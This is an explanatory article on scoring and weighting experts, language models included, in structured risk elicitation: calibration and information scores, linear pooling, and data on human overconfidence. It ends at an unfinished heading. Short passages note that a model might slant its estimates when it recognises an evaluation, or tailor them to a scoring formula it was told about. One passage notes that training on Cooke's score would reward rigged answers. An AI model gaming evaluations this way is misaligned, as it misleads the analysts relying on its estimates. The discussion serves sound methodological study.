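# Scoring and weighting AI systems as experts in risk elicitation

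## How experts are asked about risk, and why AI models are now asked too

In structured expert judgment, analysts use a documented procedure to get probabilities or ranges from experts, then combine them into one estimate. Engineers, climate scientists, food safety agencies and health economists use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured. In the past few years, some risk analysts have begun to put the same questions to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The procedures were designed for people and rest on assumptions that may not hold for a language model.

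*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of estimating how likely a ransomware attack on a regional hospital is to succeed. (Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.) Nobody can run the experiment, because it would need real criminals and a real hospital. Records of past incidents are of limited help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that these records suffer from selective reporting and often establish only that an attack happened, with no detail about the tools behind it. The estimate is also a rate, for attackers of a certain skill against hospitals with certain defences, and the right answer changes when those conditions do. One successful attack would not settle it, since a success is likely if the true rate is 80% and not very surprising if it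 is 20%.

There is even less data on larger harms. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against decades of floods, but the catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened, and waiting for them to happen before checking an estimate would defeat its purpose. A hazard question is a question that data cannot answer about the probability, frequency or size of a harmful event.

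### Seed questions, target questions and quantiles

A target question is one that a study exists to answer, and a hazard question is a target question about harm. Some studies add seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert does not know. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used both target and seed questions. The target questions were about the future rates at which particular bacteria would resist particular antibiotics, and the ten seed questions were about the same rates in earlier periods, for which data existed. If an expert's ranges fit the earlier rates, the analyst has some reason to trust that expert about the future ones.

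Seed questions vary in how much they can support that inference. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) repeats the standard classification of seed questions by whether they ask for a prediction or about the past, and whether they come from the expert's own field or an adjacent one. Predictions within the field are preferable, but analysts find questions within the field harder to write. For the hospital question, a good seed might be the share of hospitals reporting an attack in a survey due out next month. A question about last year's bank fraud would be easier to find but less informative.

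Experts usually answer in quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose an expert gives 2, 6 and 15 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the percentage of hospitals that will report an attack next year. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below 2, a 50% chance that it is below 6, and a 5% chance that it is above 15. The range from 2 to 15 is the expert's 90% range. Over many questions, nine in ten of these ranges should contain the truth, and the share that do is called the expert's coverage.

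People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that in studies asking for 95% ranges, perhaps as few as 65% contained the true value. One reason may be that people pay little attention to the stated percentage. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport and to give an upper bound on the journey time that they were either 95% confident or "almost sure" about. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever request came first. This was one small sample, but if the result holds up, experts who say "95%" often mean little more than "very likely".

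*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes eliciting values of something measurable, such as the future price of oil, from eliciting probabilities. "Will this hospital suffer an attack next year?" calls for a single probability, say 6%, and the outcome is yes or no. Neither outcome shows that 6% was wrong, so an analyst needs many such forecasts before judging the forecaster. The ransomware question can take both forms. An expert can say that an attack has a 30% chance of success, or that between 10 and 60 of 100 attacks under the stated conditions would succeed, with 30 as the best guess. The second answer also shows how unsure the expert is about the rate. The distinction matters when comparing AI models with human experts, because much of the evidence on the calibration of language models comes from forecasts of events, whereas the best-known method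 for scoring human experts on risk uses quantiles.

### Four procedures

When experts are simply asked for an estimate, the way they are asked can easily change the answer. O'Hagan asked course participants for the probability that there were more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that there were more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order, and those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both. Psychologists call this anchoring. All the main elicitation procedures are designed to limit anchoring and similar biases, but they differ in how much experts learn of one another's views and in whether a formula or the group produces the final estimate.

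Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by testing them. Each expert privately answers the seed questions and the target questions. The analyst scores the seed answers on calibration (how often the truth falls where the expert said it would) and information (how concentrated the expert's distributions are), turns the scores into weights, and can give zero weight to experts who fall below a cut-off. The final estimate is a linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The experts do not need to discuss the target questions. Soares and colleagues call the method "meritocratic", but they note that good seed questions can be hard to find and that the weighting may favour experts who are well informed but biased.

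Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, relies on anonymous rounds. Experts send in estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates in response, traditionally until their answers converge. There is no settled definition of convergence, and for single values, Soares and colleagues found definitions of consensus ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem in its version by asking for full distributions and pooling them by formula after a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity protects junior experts from the influence of famous ones, but experts working remotely may not follow their instructions. O'Hagan recounts that in the authority's first attempt, the experts received detailed instructions by email, and their answers showed that they had either not read or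 not fully understood them.

In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, a facilitator guides experts towards agreement. Experts first write down privately the lowest and highest values they find plausible, then a median, then quartiles (the values that split each half into two equally likely parts). Starting with the extremes makes people consider the whole range of possibilities, and because the two extremes pull the median in opposite directions, their anchoring effects should roughly cancel. The facilitator then reveals the answers and leads a discussion of why they differ. Complete agreement is rare, so the group settles on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. In a 2014 workshop that O'Hagan ran for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, five experts spent a morning on training and evidence before they began estimating the number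 of long-term illnesses among people over 85 in 2035. Discussion lets experts use each other's knowledge, but a forceful speaker can dominate, and the search for agreement can make a group overconfident.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss their estimates but do not have to agree. They estimate privately, discuss the anonymised results with a facilitator, and estimate privately again. The analyst then averages the final answers, and can weight them equally or by performance on seed questions, as in the Classical Model. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) lists the four questions put to each expert: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Because experts choose their own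 confidence level, they need not fit their beliefs to a 90% range.

Nobody knows which of these works best. O'Hagan points out that a fair trial would have to assign many genuine experts at random to different procedures and then learn the true answers, which rarely become known. Williams and colleagues compared the Classical Model, SHELF and equal weights in one study for a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. The study had only one panel on one subject, and it is stronger evidence for combining experts' judgments than for any particular way of combining them.

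### Why analysts turn to language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. When given a description of a hazard and asked for three quantiles with reasons, it will produce them within minutes on almost any subject. To build a panel, analysts commonly prompt one base model several times, each time with a different persona, such as a hospital security officer or someone who tests defences by attacking them. Lorenz and Fritz also use a model as the facilitator.

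The reasons for asking AI models are largely practical. A three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to figures Lorenz and Fritz cite, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. NUREG-1150, the American government's risk assessment of five nuclear plants, took years and several hundred experts. Few organisations can pay for that, and few subjects stay unchanged for that long. There is rarely money to reconvene a panel when new evidence arrives. An analyst can rerun a model the same afternoon, or remove one piece of evidence to see whether the estimate depended on it.

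Risk models require much more work from experts because they break a hazard into steps and need a number for each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a single model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the hazard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime that need thousands of estimates.

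Such people are also hard to recruit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 specialists for their human panel, and nine accepted. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a smaller study of how much AI help would raise the odds of a criminal group producing working malware, received complete answers from seven of the twenty experts invited. Part of the case for trying AI models is that these small volunteer panels are a weak standard to compare them with.

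Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe compared three sources of estimates: specialists in the field, skilled general forecasters, and LLMs simulating experts. Specialists had the highest validity but were the scarcest. Participants were divided on the simulated experts. Some distrusted them as new and unproven, but there was strong interest in whether they could stand in for people, and participants found it promising that LLM estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. Correlation offers limited reassurance, because an estimator that doubled every true rate would correlate perfectly with the truth and still mislead anyone setting a safety threshold. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling calibration against known answers an unresolved challenge. They add that human expert groups disagree enough on these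 subjects to make the human benchmark uncertain too.

Jackson and colleagues have other reservations, some of which apply to any hazard. A model's estimates reflect the text it learned from, and earlier work they cite found a bias toward well-represented contexts and inconsistency between models. Their concern about circularity applies mainly when the hazard is AI itself, rather than ice sheets or reactor valves. The model giving the estimates is then the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and a capable model that recognises an evaluation might slant its answers. This problem is not wholly new, since human experts can also have a stake in the result, and Soares and colleagues count such motives among the standard biases. Legitimacy is also a concern, because policymakers may accept a panel of named professors but refuse an equally accurate program. Jackson and colleagues would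 not exclude LLM estimates on any of these grounds, but they want them produced within a structured process like the ones used for people and combined with human oversight.

### Scoring, weighting and counting

It is easy to run an AI model through an elicitation procedure designed for human experts, but harder to tell whether the steps mean the same thing for a model as they do for a person. That depends on the answers to three questions.

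Seed questions work differently for models than for people. A seed question tests how well experts judge the limits of their own knowledge, and it works only if they do not already know the answer. The answer may have been in a model's training text, in which case a narrow and accurate range shows memory rather than judgment. However, a model does not tire. Williams and colleagues name the demand on experts' time as a major drawback of adding seed questions, and this drawback almost disappears with a model. It is also less clear what is being scored, because a different prompt or persona can change the same base model's answers.

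Weighting a model by its score assumes that whoever does well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. O'Hagan observes that even for people, the evidence for this comes from using weights based on some seed questions to predict others, not from the target questions. There is a particular reason to doubt the assumption for models. Analysts draw seed questions from subjects with good records, about which much has been written, but they ask hazard questions because good records are missing. If models do better on well-documented subjects, a high score may be least informative about the hazard questions, which matter most.

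Averaging the answers of several AI models, like averaging those of several experts, helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave a single base model five personas, whose answers may all repeat the same mistake. O'Hagan's advice to facilitators, that an argument does not become twice as valid because two people make it, applies here too. Using models from different companies should help, but they have learned from much of the same public text, so ten of them may provide far less information than ten specialists who trained and worked separately.

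## How calibration and informativeness are scored and turned into weights

In Cooke's Classical Model, an expert's weight comes from calibration and information scores on the seed questions. The formulas don't require the expert to be a person, and Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, allows the expert to be "a human assessor, a computer code, or some combination of the two". An analyst can therefore score a language model in the same way, though interpreting the result is harder.

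### Calibration

Suppose an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for N seed questions. On each question the three values mark off four bins: up to the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and everything above. If the expert judges their own uncertainty correctly, the truth lands in these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the truths in each bin, divides by N to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures the gap between s and p as

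I(s; p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where an empty bin adds nothing. Statisticians call this relative information, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart.

A gap of a given size is stronger evidence when it comes from more questions, so the analyst multiplies it by 2N. If the bin probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, then for large N the result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value:

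C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s; p)).

A calibration score of 0.10 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly one time in ten by chance. It does not mean that the expert has a 10% chance of being calibrated.

The score also differs from coverage. Two experts whose 90% ranges each contain nine out of ten true values can have very different scores. An expert with bin counts of 0, 5, 4 and 1 scores 0.68, while one with counts of 0, 1, 8 and 1 scores about 0.06 because their medians are nearly always too low. A report that gives only the coverage of an AI model's ranges would not show that fault.

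With ten seeds, the usual number, a perfect match is impossible because each outer bin would have to contain half a true value. The best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, score at 0.83. They note that a score of 1 needs at least twenty seeds. They also show that some differences in score mean little, using an imaginary expert who has the top score and then changes four medians to equal the true values. The answers have improved, but the score drops to 0.39 because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, which makes the counts 1, 6, 2 and 1.

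That quirk matters more for a language model, which may have read the answers. If a model remembered all ten answers and gave each as its median, its counts would be 0, 10, 0 and 0, and its calibration score about 0.001. If rounding pushed half of its medians just below the truth, the counts would be 0, 5, 5 and 0 and the score 0.55, but neither score would measure the model's judgment.

### Information

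An expert could be well calibrated and useless by giving the same enormous ranges every time, and the information score is there to separate such an expert from one who knows more. For each question the analyst finds the smallest interval, from L to U, that contains every expert's quantiles and, on a seed question, the truth. Adding a margin of 10% at each end gives the intrinsic range:

L* = L − 0.1(U − L), U* = U + 0.1(U − L).

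The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin, with 5% between L* and the first quantile, 45% between the first and second, and so on. If rₖ is the fraction of the intrinsic range that bin k takes up, the information score for the question is

Inf = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seeds. An expert whose distribution is uniform over the whole range scores zero. The truth enters only through the endpoints of the range, so a narrow answer scores well whether it is right or wrong.

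The informativeness score measures how far a distribution is from uniform, which is not quite the same as how narrow it is. Hanea and Nane give examples on a scale of 0 to 100, using 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though their 90% range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because nearly half the probability is between 15 and 17.

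Two choices by the analyst affect the information scores. The first is the scale. Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale when the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, as they do for many hazard questions. On an ordinary scale that runs up to one in a hundred, annual probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred thousand are practically the same point. The second choice is who sits on the panel, because everyone's quantiles help to set the intrinsic range. One expert or erratic model that gives an absurdly high upper quantile makes all the others look informative and shrinks the differences between their scores.

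### From two scores to one weight

An expert's unnormalised weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off α:

w = C × Inf if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise.

Dividing each weight by the total makes them sum to one. Cooke describes three ways to set the cut-off α. The analyst can try every possible value and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seeds, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The analyst can also fix α at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to include every expert. Another option is to search directly for the weights that give the best combined score, but Cooke found that these weights bear little relation to how well the individual experts did, which would make them hard to defend to the experts.

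A variant called item weights replaces the average information score with the score for each question. Experts can then reduce their own influence on a question by giving a wider range, but this only works if they do so when they know less.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result through the intrinsic range. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examine, only two experts had any weight, but removing a third, whose weight was zero, lowered the calibration score of the combination from 0.7 to 0.3. So an analyst who adds an AI model to a human panel and gives it no weight may still change the result.

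Calibration is supposed to dominate the product. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. This pattern comes from human panels, and the formulas don't guarantee it for a panel that includes a model.

### A specialist and a model

Suppose a security specialist and a language model answer ten seed questions about percentages, with 0 to 100 as the intrinsic range. To keep the arithmetic simple, the specialist gives quantiles of 10, 40 and 80 every time, and the model gives 30, 40 and 50. The truth falls outside the specialist's range twice and outside the model's four times. The lower half of the table covers a case with fifty seed questions and the same proportions.

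| | Specialist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| Bin counts, ten seeds | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2N·I(s; p) | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 48% | 52% |
| Bin counts, fifty seeds | 5, 20, 20, 5 | 10, 15, 15, 10 |
| 2N·I(s; p) | 4.44 | 31.12 |
| Calibration score | 0.22 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Product | 0.029 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
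| Weight | 99.997% | 0.003% |

With ten seed questions, the model gets slightly more than half the weight, although its 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. Its calibration score is about eight times lower than the specialist's, but its information score is about nine times higher. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 would not exclude the model, which scores 0.10. With fifty seed questions and the same 60% coverage, the model gets almost no weight. The specialist's calibration score also falls, from 0.83 to 0.22, because 80% coverage is harder to attribute to bad luck over fifty questions than over ten.

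The ten-seed result is also fragile because it relies on the chi-square approximation, which Hanea and Nane found by simulation to fit poorly at ten seeds. Listing every way ten truths can fall into four bins gives the exact p-values. The specialist's is 1, since no other outcome is closer to the stated probabilities, and the model's is about 0.06. Using the exact values lowers the model's weight from 52% to about 35%, so the specialist gets more weight than the model.

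The intrinsic range matters as much. An analyst can fix it at 0 to 100 for percentages, but the 10% rule would give a range of only 3 to 87 on a question where the truth lies between 10 and 80. The specialist's information score would then fall from 0.13 to about 0.03, and the model's only to 0.99. The specialist's score falls so low because the specialist's own quantiles largely set the range, which makes the specialist's distribution almost uniform over it. If most seeds were like this, the model's weight would rise well above half. The scoring is therefore tilted against the person when the panel consists of one person and a model that gives narrow intervals. In a panel of ten people, one cautious member has less effect on the range used to score everyone.

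Cooke says that ten seed questions can reveal only gross differences in performance, but defends the number as a compromise to limit the burden on experts. That burden does not apply to an AI model, so there is little excuse for scoring one on only ten questions.

### Pooling distributions and averaging quantiles

The final estimate is a linear pool. If fₑ is the density of expert e's distribution for the target question and the weights sum to one, the pooled density is

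f = Σ wₑ fₑ.

If the specialist and the model answer the target question as they answered the seeds, the ten-seed weights give a pooled 90% range of about 12 to 77, with a median of 40. The fifty-seed weights give 10 to 80. The difference is small because a linear pool keeps the tails of a wide distribution even at half weight. An overconfident model distorts the result much less in a pool than it would alone, where its range would be 30 to 50. A model with both a narrow range and a wrong median would distort the pool more.

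TU Delft's *More on averaging quantiles*, a page from an online course, has a fictional example in which two experts disagree completely about the probability that a dike will fail under severe conditions. The first gives 2%, 5% and 10% as the three quantiles, and the second gives 75%, 85% and 90%. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the pool has quantiles of 2%, 6% and 86%. The second expert barely changes the median but raises the top quantile far above the first expert's 10%, which may be appropriate for a warning from a minority. With equal weights, the pool has quantiles of 2%, 46% and 90%. That median is a poor summary, because neither expert thinks a value near 46% is at all likely.

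Averaging the quantiles themselves is simpler because it requires no distributions, but it can produce a confident range that both experts would reject. It does so for the dike, where the averages are 38.5%, 45% and 50%. Similarly, if two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a range to which each expert gives a probability of at most 5%.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains what goes wrong. With two experts whose distributions have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the equally weighted linear pool is

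(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4.

The second term is the experts' disagreement. The variance of the quantile average has no such term, so it stays the same however far apart the experts are. Averaging quantiles is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at matching quantiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to its smallest input. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with 0.01 and 0.99, which have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of about 0.02. In 49 studies with human experts, Cooke found that the quantile average had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool did in two.

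Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that the quantile average has the same mean as the probability average and is always sharper, and they argue that it can forecast better. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that the linear pool can be too wide. Both points are sound when forecasters have similar data and differ only slightly, as economists do about next year's growth. When nobody has data, disagreement between experts is some of the best evidence of how uncertain the answer is. Quantile averaging discards that disagreement, so it is the wrong method for hazard questions.

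### Scoring probabilities of events

When the question is whether an event will happen, there are no quantiles to score. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, set out Cooke's version for events. The expert sorts events into ten bins by probability: 0 to 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on. The midpoints, 0.05, 0.15 and up to 0.95, serve as the stated probabilities pᵢ. If the expert puts nᵢ events in bin i and a share sᵢ of them happen, the gap for that bin is

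I(sᵢ, pᵢ) = sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)).

The analyst adds up 2nᵢ·I(sᵢ, pᵢ) over the ten bins and takes the p-value from a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

This version needs far more questions. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) should both be at least 4 in each bin. The lowest bin then needs 80 events, and an expert who uses all ten bins needs 288. Few human panels could answer that many questions, which helps to explain why the event version has had only a couple of real applications. A model could, so the method may suit models better than the people it was designed for. It still would not test calibration on rare hazards, because probabilities of 9% and 0.01% both fall in the lowest bin. Testing a bin centred on one in a thousand would take 4,000 events.

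Hanea and Nane also propose a score with an exact distribution, which works with fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the number that the stated probabilities imply, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Nane and Cooke (2024) give an example in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 in each of ten probability bins. For the first, it rains on 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 of the hundred days. For the second, it rains on one day in each of the five lower bins and on 99 days in each of the five upper ones. Cooke's event score is 1 for the first forecaster and practically zero for the second. Both are perfect on the exact score, because each forecaster's probabilities imply 500 rainy days and there were 500.

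### Brier, logarithmic and interval scores

Most researchers who test forecasts, whether from people or from language models, score each question separately and average the results. The Brier score, in the form that Nane and Cooke use, is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. Both are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score on each question only by stating exactly what they believe.

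The second rain forecaster scores much better on both measures, with a mean Brier score of 0.18 against 0.34 and a mean logarithmic score of −0.32 against −0.50. Nane and Cooke take this as a warning, since anyone who acted on the second forecaster's stated probabilities would be badly misled. But the second forecaster also separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, so someone with the full record could read "55%" as "99%" and have excellent forecasts. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and which matters more depends on whether anyone will correct the probabilities before using them. Calibration matters more for a risk analyst who puts a model's probability straight into a calculation.

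The Brier and logarithmic scores also behave very differently for small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 1.96 and 2.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. On questions about rare hazards, a model could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and its average Brier score would barely change.

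For a range from L to U that should contain the truth y with probability 1 − α, where α here is the permitted share of misses, the interval score is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range).

A lower score is better. For a 90% range, each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Unlike the calibration score, this score therefore depends on the size of a miss. In the example above, the model's ranges are 50 percentage points narrower than the specialist's, which lowers its total score by 500 over ten questions. The model still scores worse than the specialist if its misses exceed the specialist's by more than 25 percentage points in total.

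The rules must fix the confidence level, or a forecaster can get a better score by misstating their uncertainty. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. By Nane and Cooke's figures, the honest central 90% range has an expected score of 0.95, where lower is better. A forecaster who claims that the single point 0.5 has a 40% chance of being right gets 0.83. If the rules require a 90% range, the same point scores 5. The IDEA protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level, so it would not prevent this manipulation.

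The interval score is also in the units of the question, so an analyst cannot sensibly add an error in metres to one in deaths per year. The continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole distribution with the outcome, has the same problem, and it too can let sharpness make up for inaccuracy. When the truth is uniform between 0 and 1, a forecast spread evenly over 0 to 0.7 has the same expected score as one spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7, about 0.197, although the first rules out 30% of the possible truths and the second 60%.

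### Honesty and the objection to the calibration score

Cooke does not weight experts by scores of this kind because, as he and Nane put it, "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality". Suppose an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the Brier or logarithmic rule, the expert's total score is the same whether the coin comes up heads 50 times or 100 times. Distinguishing between those two records requires a score for the whole set of answers.

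The calibration score gives a weaker guarantee of honesty than a proper scoring rule would. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reports earlier critics' objection that the score is not proper. The reply is that the weights are asymptotically strictly proper, and Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the proof. It assumes an expert who regards the seeds as independent, with the same bin probabilities on each. If the expert states the quantiles honestly, then under the expert's own beliefs the statistic 2N·I(s; p) converges to its chi-square distribution as N grows, and the expected calibration score approaches one half. If the expert misstates the quantiles, the observed shares converge on something other than p. I(s; p) then stays above some positive number, so 2N·I(s;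 p) grows without limit and the calibration score goes to zero. Multiplying by the information score cannot offset this as long as the information score stays between fixed positive limits.

Colson and Cooke acknowledge that weights without a cut-off do not meet the proof's conditions. The proof also assumes a fixed cut-off, but the optimised cut-off depends on the whole panel's answers.

Cooke is therefore right about the long run, but the critics' objection holds for any actual study. How much this matters depends on what an expert could gain, and with ten seeds, ordinary shading gains almost nothing. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth 93% of the time can expect a calibration score of about 0.45, compared with 0.44 for one whose ranges contain it 90% of the time.

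An expert can still rig the scores deliberately. Suppose an expert knows only that all ten answers are percentages between 3 and 97. On four questions the expert gives quantiles of 1, 98 and 99, so the truth must fall in the second bin. On four more the expert gives 1, 2 and 99, which puts it in the third. On one question the expert gives 97, 98 and 99, and on the last 1, 2 and 3. The counts are certain to be 1, 4, 4 and 1, and the calibration score is 0.83. The information score is also high, averaging about 1.9, because eight of the distributions put 45% of their probability into a single percentage point and the other two put 90% into two. The product of the two scores is about fourteen times that of the specialist in the table. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes the same bin probabilities on every question. The scoring rule doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, but a facilitator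 who sees such answers will ask for an explanation, and a professional has a reputation to lose.

### What propriety is for when the expert is a model

A scoring rule can make people honest only if they care about the score. A language model doesn't gain or lose anything from its weight once its training is over, so propriety is irrelevant as an incentive. The analyst can then choose a score solely by whether it identifies the sources worth listening to. This removes part of the case against the calibration score and one of the arguments for it.

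The incentive moves to whoever sets the model up. An analyst can try twenty prompts or personas and keep the one with the best score. Suppose the model's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time under every prompt. If results were independent across prompts, there would be a 97% chance that under at least one prompt the ranges contained the truth for eight or more of ten seeds. Answers from one base model are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but the selected score will still overstate the model's performance. No scoring rule prevents this, but the analyst can correct for it by choosing the prompt on one set of seeds and computing the weight on another.

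The situation changes if a developer trains a model on the score itself. The first stage of training usually already uses a logarithmic score for predicting the next piece of text, but this rewards accuracy about what people write, which is not the same as accuracy about hospitals or dikes. A developer who wanted honest probabilities about hazards could train the model further on questions with known outcomes, using the Brier or logarithmic score. Both are strictly proper on each question, so the best strategy is to report the probability that the evidence supports. Training on the product of calibration and information would be a mistake, because the rigged answers above earn a very high score, repeated trial and error is good at finding such answers, and no facilitator would be there to question them.

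A score that is proper for each question is therefore safer to train on, while a score for the whole set of answers shows whether a finished model's stated ranges can be taken at face value. A model trained on the second kind of score should not be weighted by it. Finished models may have a milder version of the same problem. Good practice requires analysts to explain the scoring to human experts, and a capable model given the same explanation might tailor its answers to the formula. Analysts can leave the explanation out of the model's briefing with no drawback.

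## What decades of data on human experts show

Weighting experts by their scores makes sense only if those who do well on some questions tend to do well on others. Researchers have a lot of data on this for human experts, because every study that uses the Classical Model produces a record of each expert's quantiles for the seed questions, along with the true answers. Cooke and his colleagues have collected these records for decades in the Delft database, named after the Dutch university where they developed the method.

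### The Delft database

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 expert panels that had worked under contract for organisations with a decision to make. Each of these early studies used between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions. Colson and Cooke then gathered 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, which had better funding and documentation. Their subjects included errors by air traffic controllers, eruptions of Vesuvius, carp in Lake Erie and the spread of a brain disease from deer to people. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the newer set to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Most of the results below come from this set.

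The studies are less varied than their number suggests. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) lists 33 studies, eight of which dealt with grants from a single American foundation. Cooke also wrote or co-wrote most of the analyses that favour his method. However, the data are public, and his critics have used them too.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

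About three quarters of the 530 experts have a calibration score below 0.05, compared with about one in twenty if all of them were perfectly calibrated. On ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four true values, with the errors spread evenly, scores 0.10, and one who misses five scores about 0.014. So unless their medians were badly biased, many of these experts gave 90% ranges that contained little more than half of the true values.

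McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about 50% of the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and not the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower.

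In the Delft data, coverage can differ widely within one panel. Nane and Cooke print the results of a 2018 study of ice sheets, in which 20 experts each answered 16 seed questions. The true value fell inside the expert's 90% range in 173 of the 320 cases and, at the printed precision, on its boundary in another 19, so coverage was between 54% and 60%. One expert's ranges contained 3 of the 16 true values, and another's contained 14. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) examined about 5,000 of the 90% ranges in the Delft database and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions.

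The way an analyst asks for a range also affects how overconfident experts are. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an experiment that asked experts the IDEA protocol's four questions. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less than in earlier studies.

Pooling experts' answers helps more. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues had 58 people in eight groups answer 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. Only 23 of the 58 had a calibration score above 0.05. Combining each group's answers in an equally weighted linear pool gave 90% ranges with a median coverage of 85%. Averaging the quantiles instead gave 77%.

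These figures are the human baseline for judging a language model. A model whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time is badly overconfident, but no more so than a typical human expert. The pooled judgment of several people is a harder standard to meet.

### Testing weights on questions that did not set them

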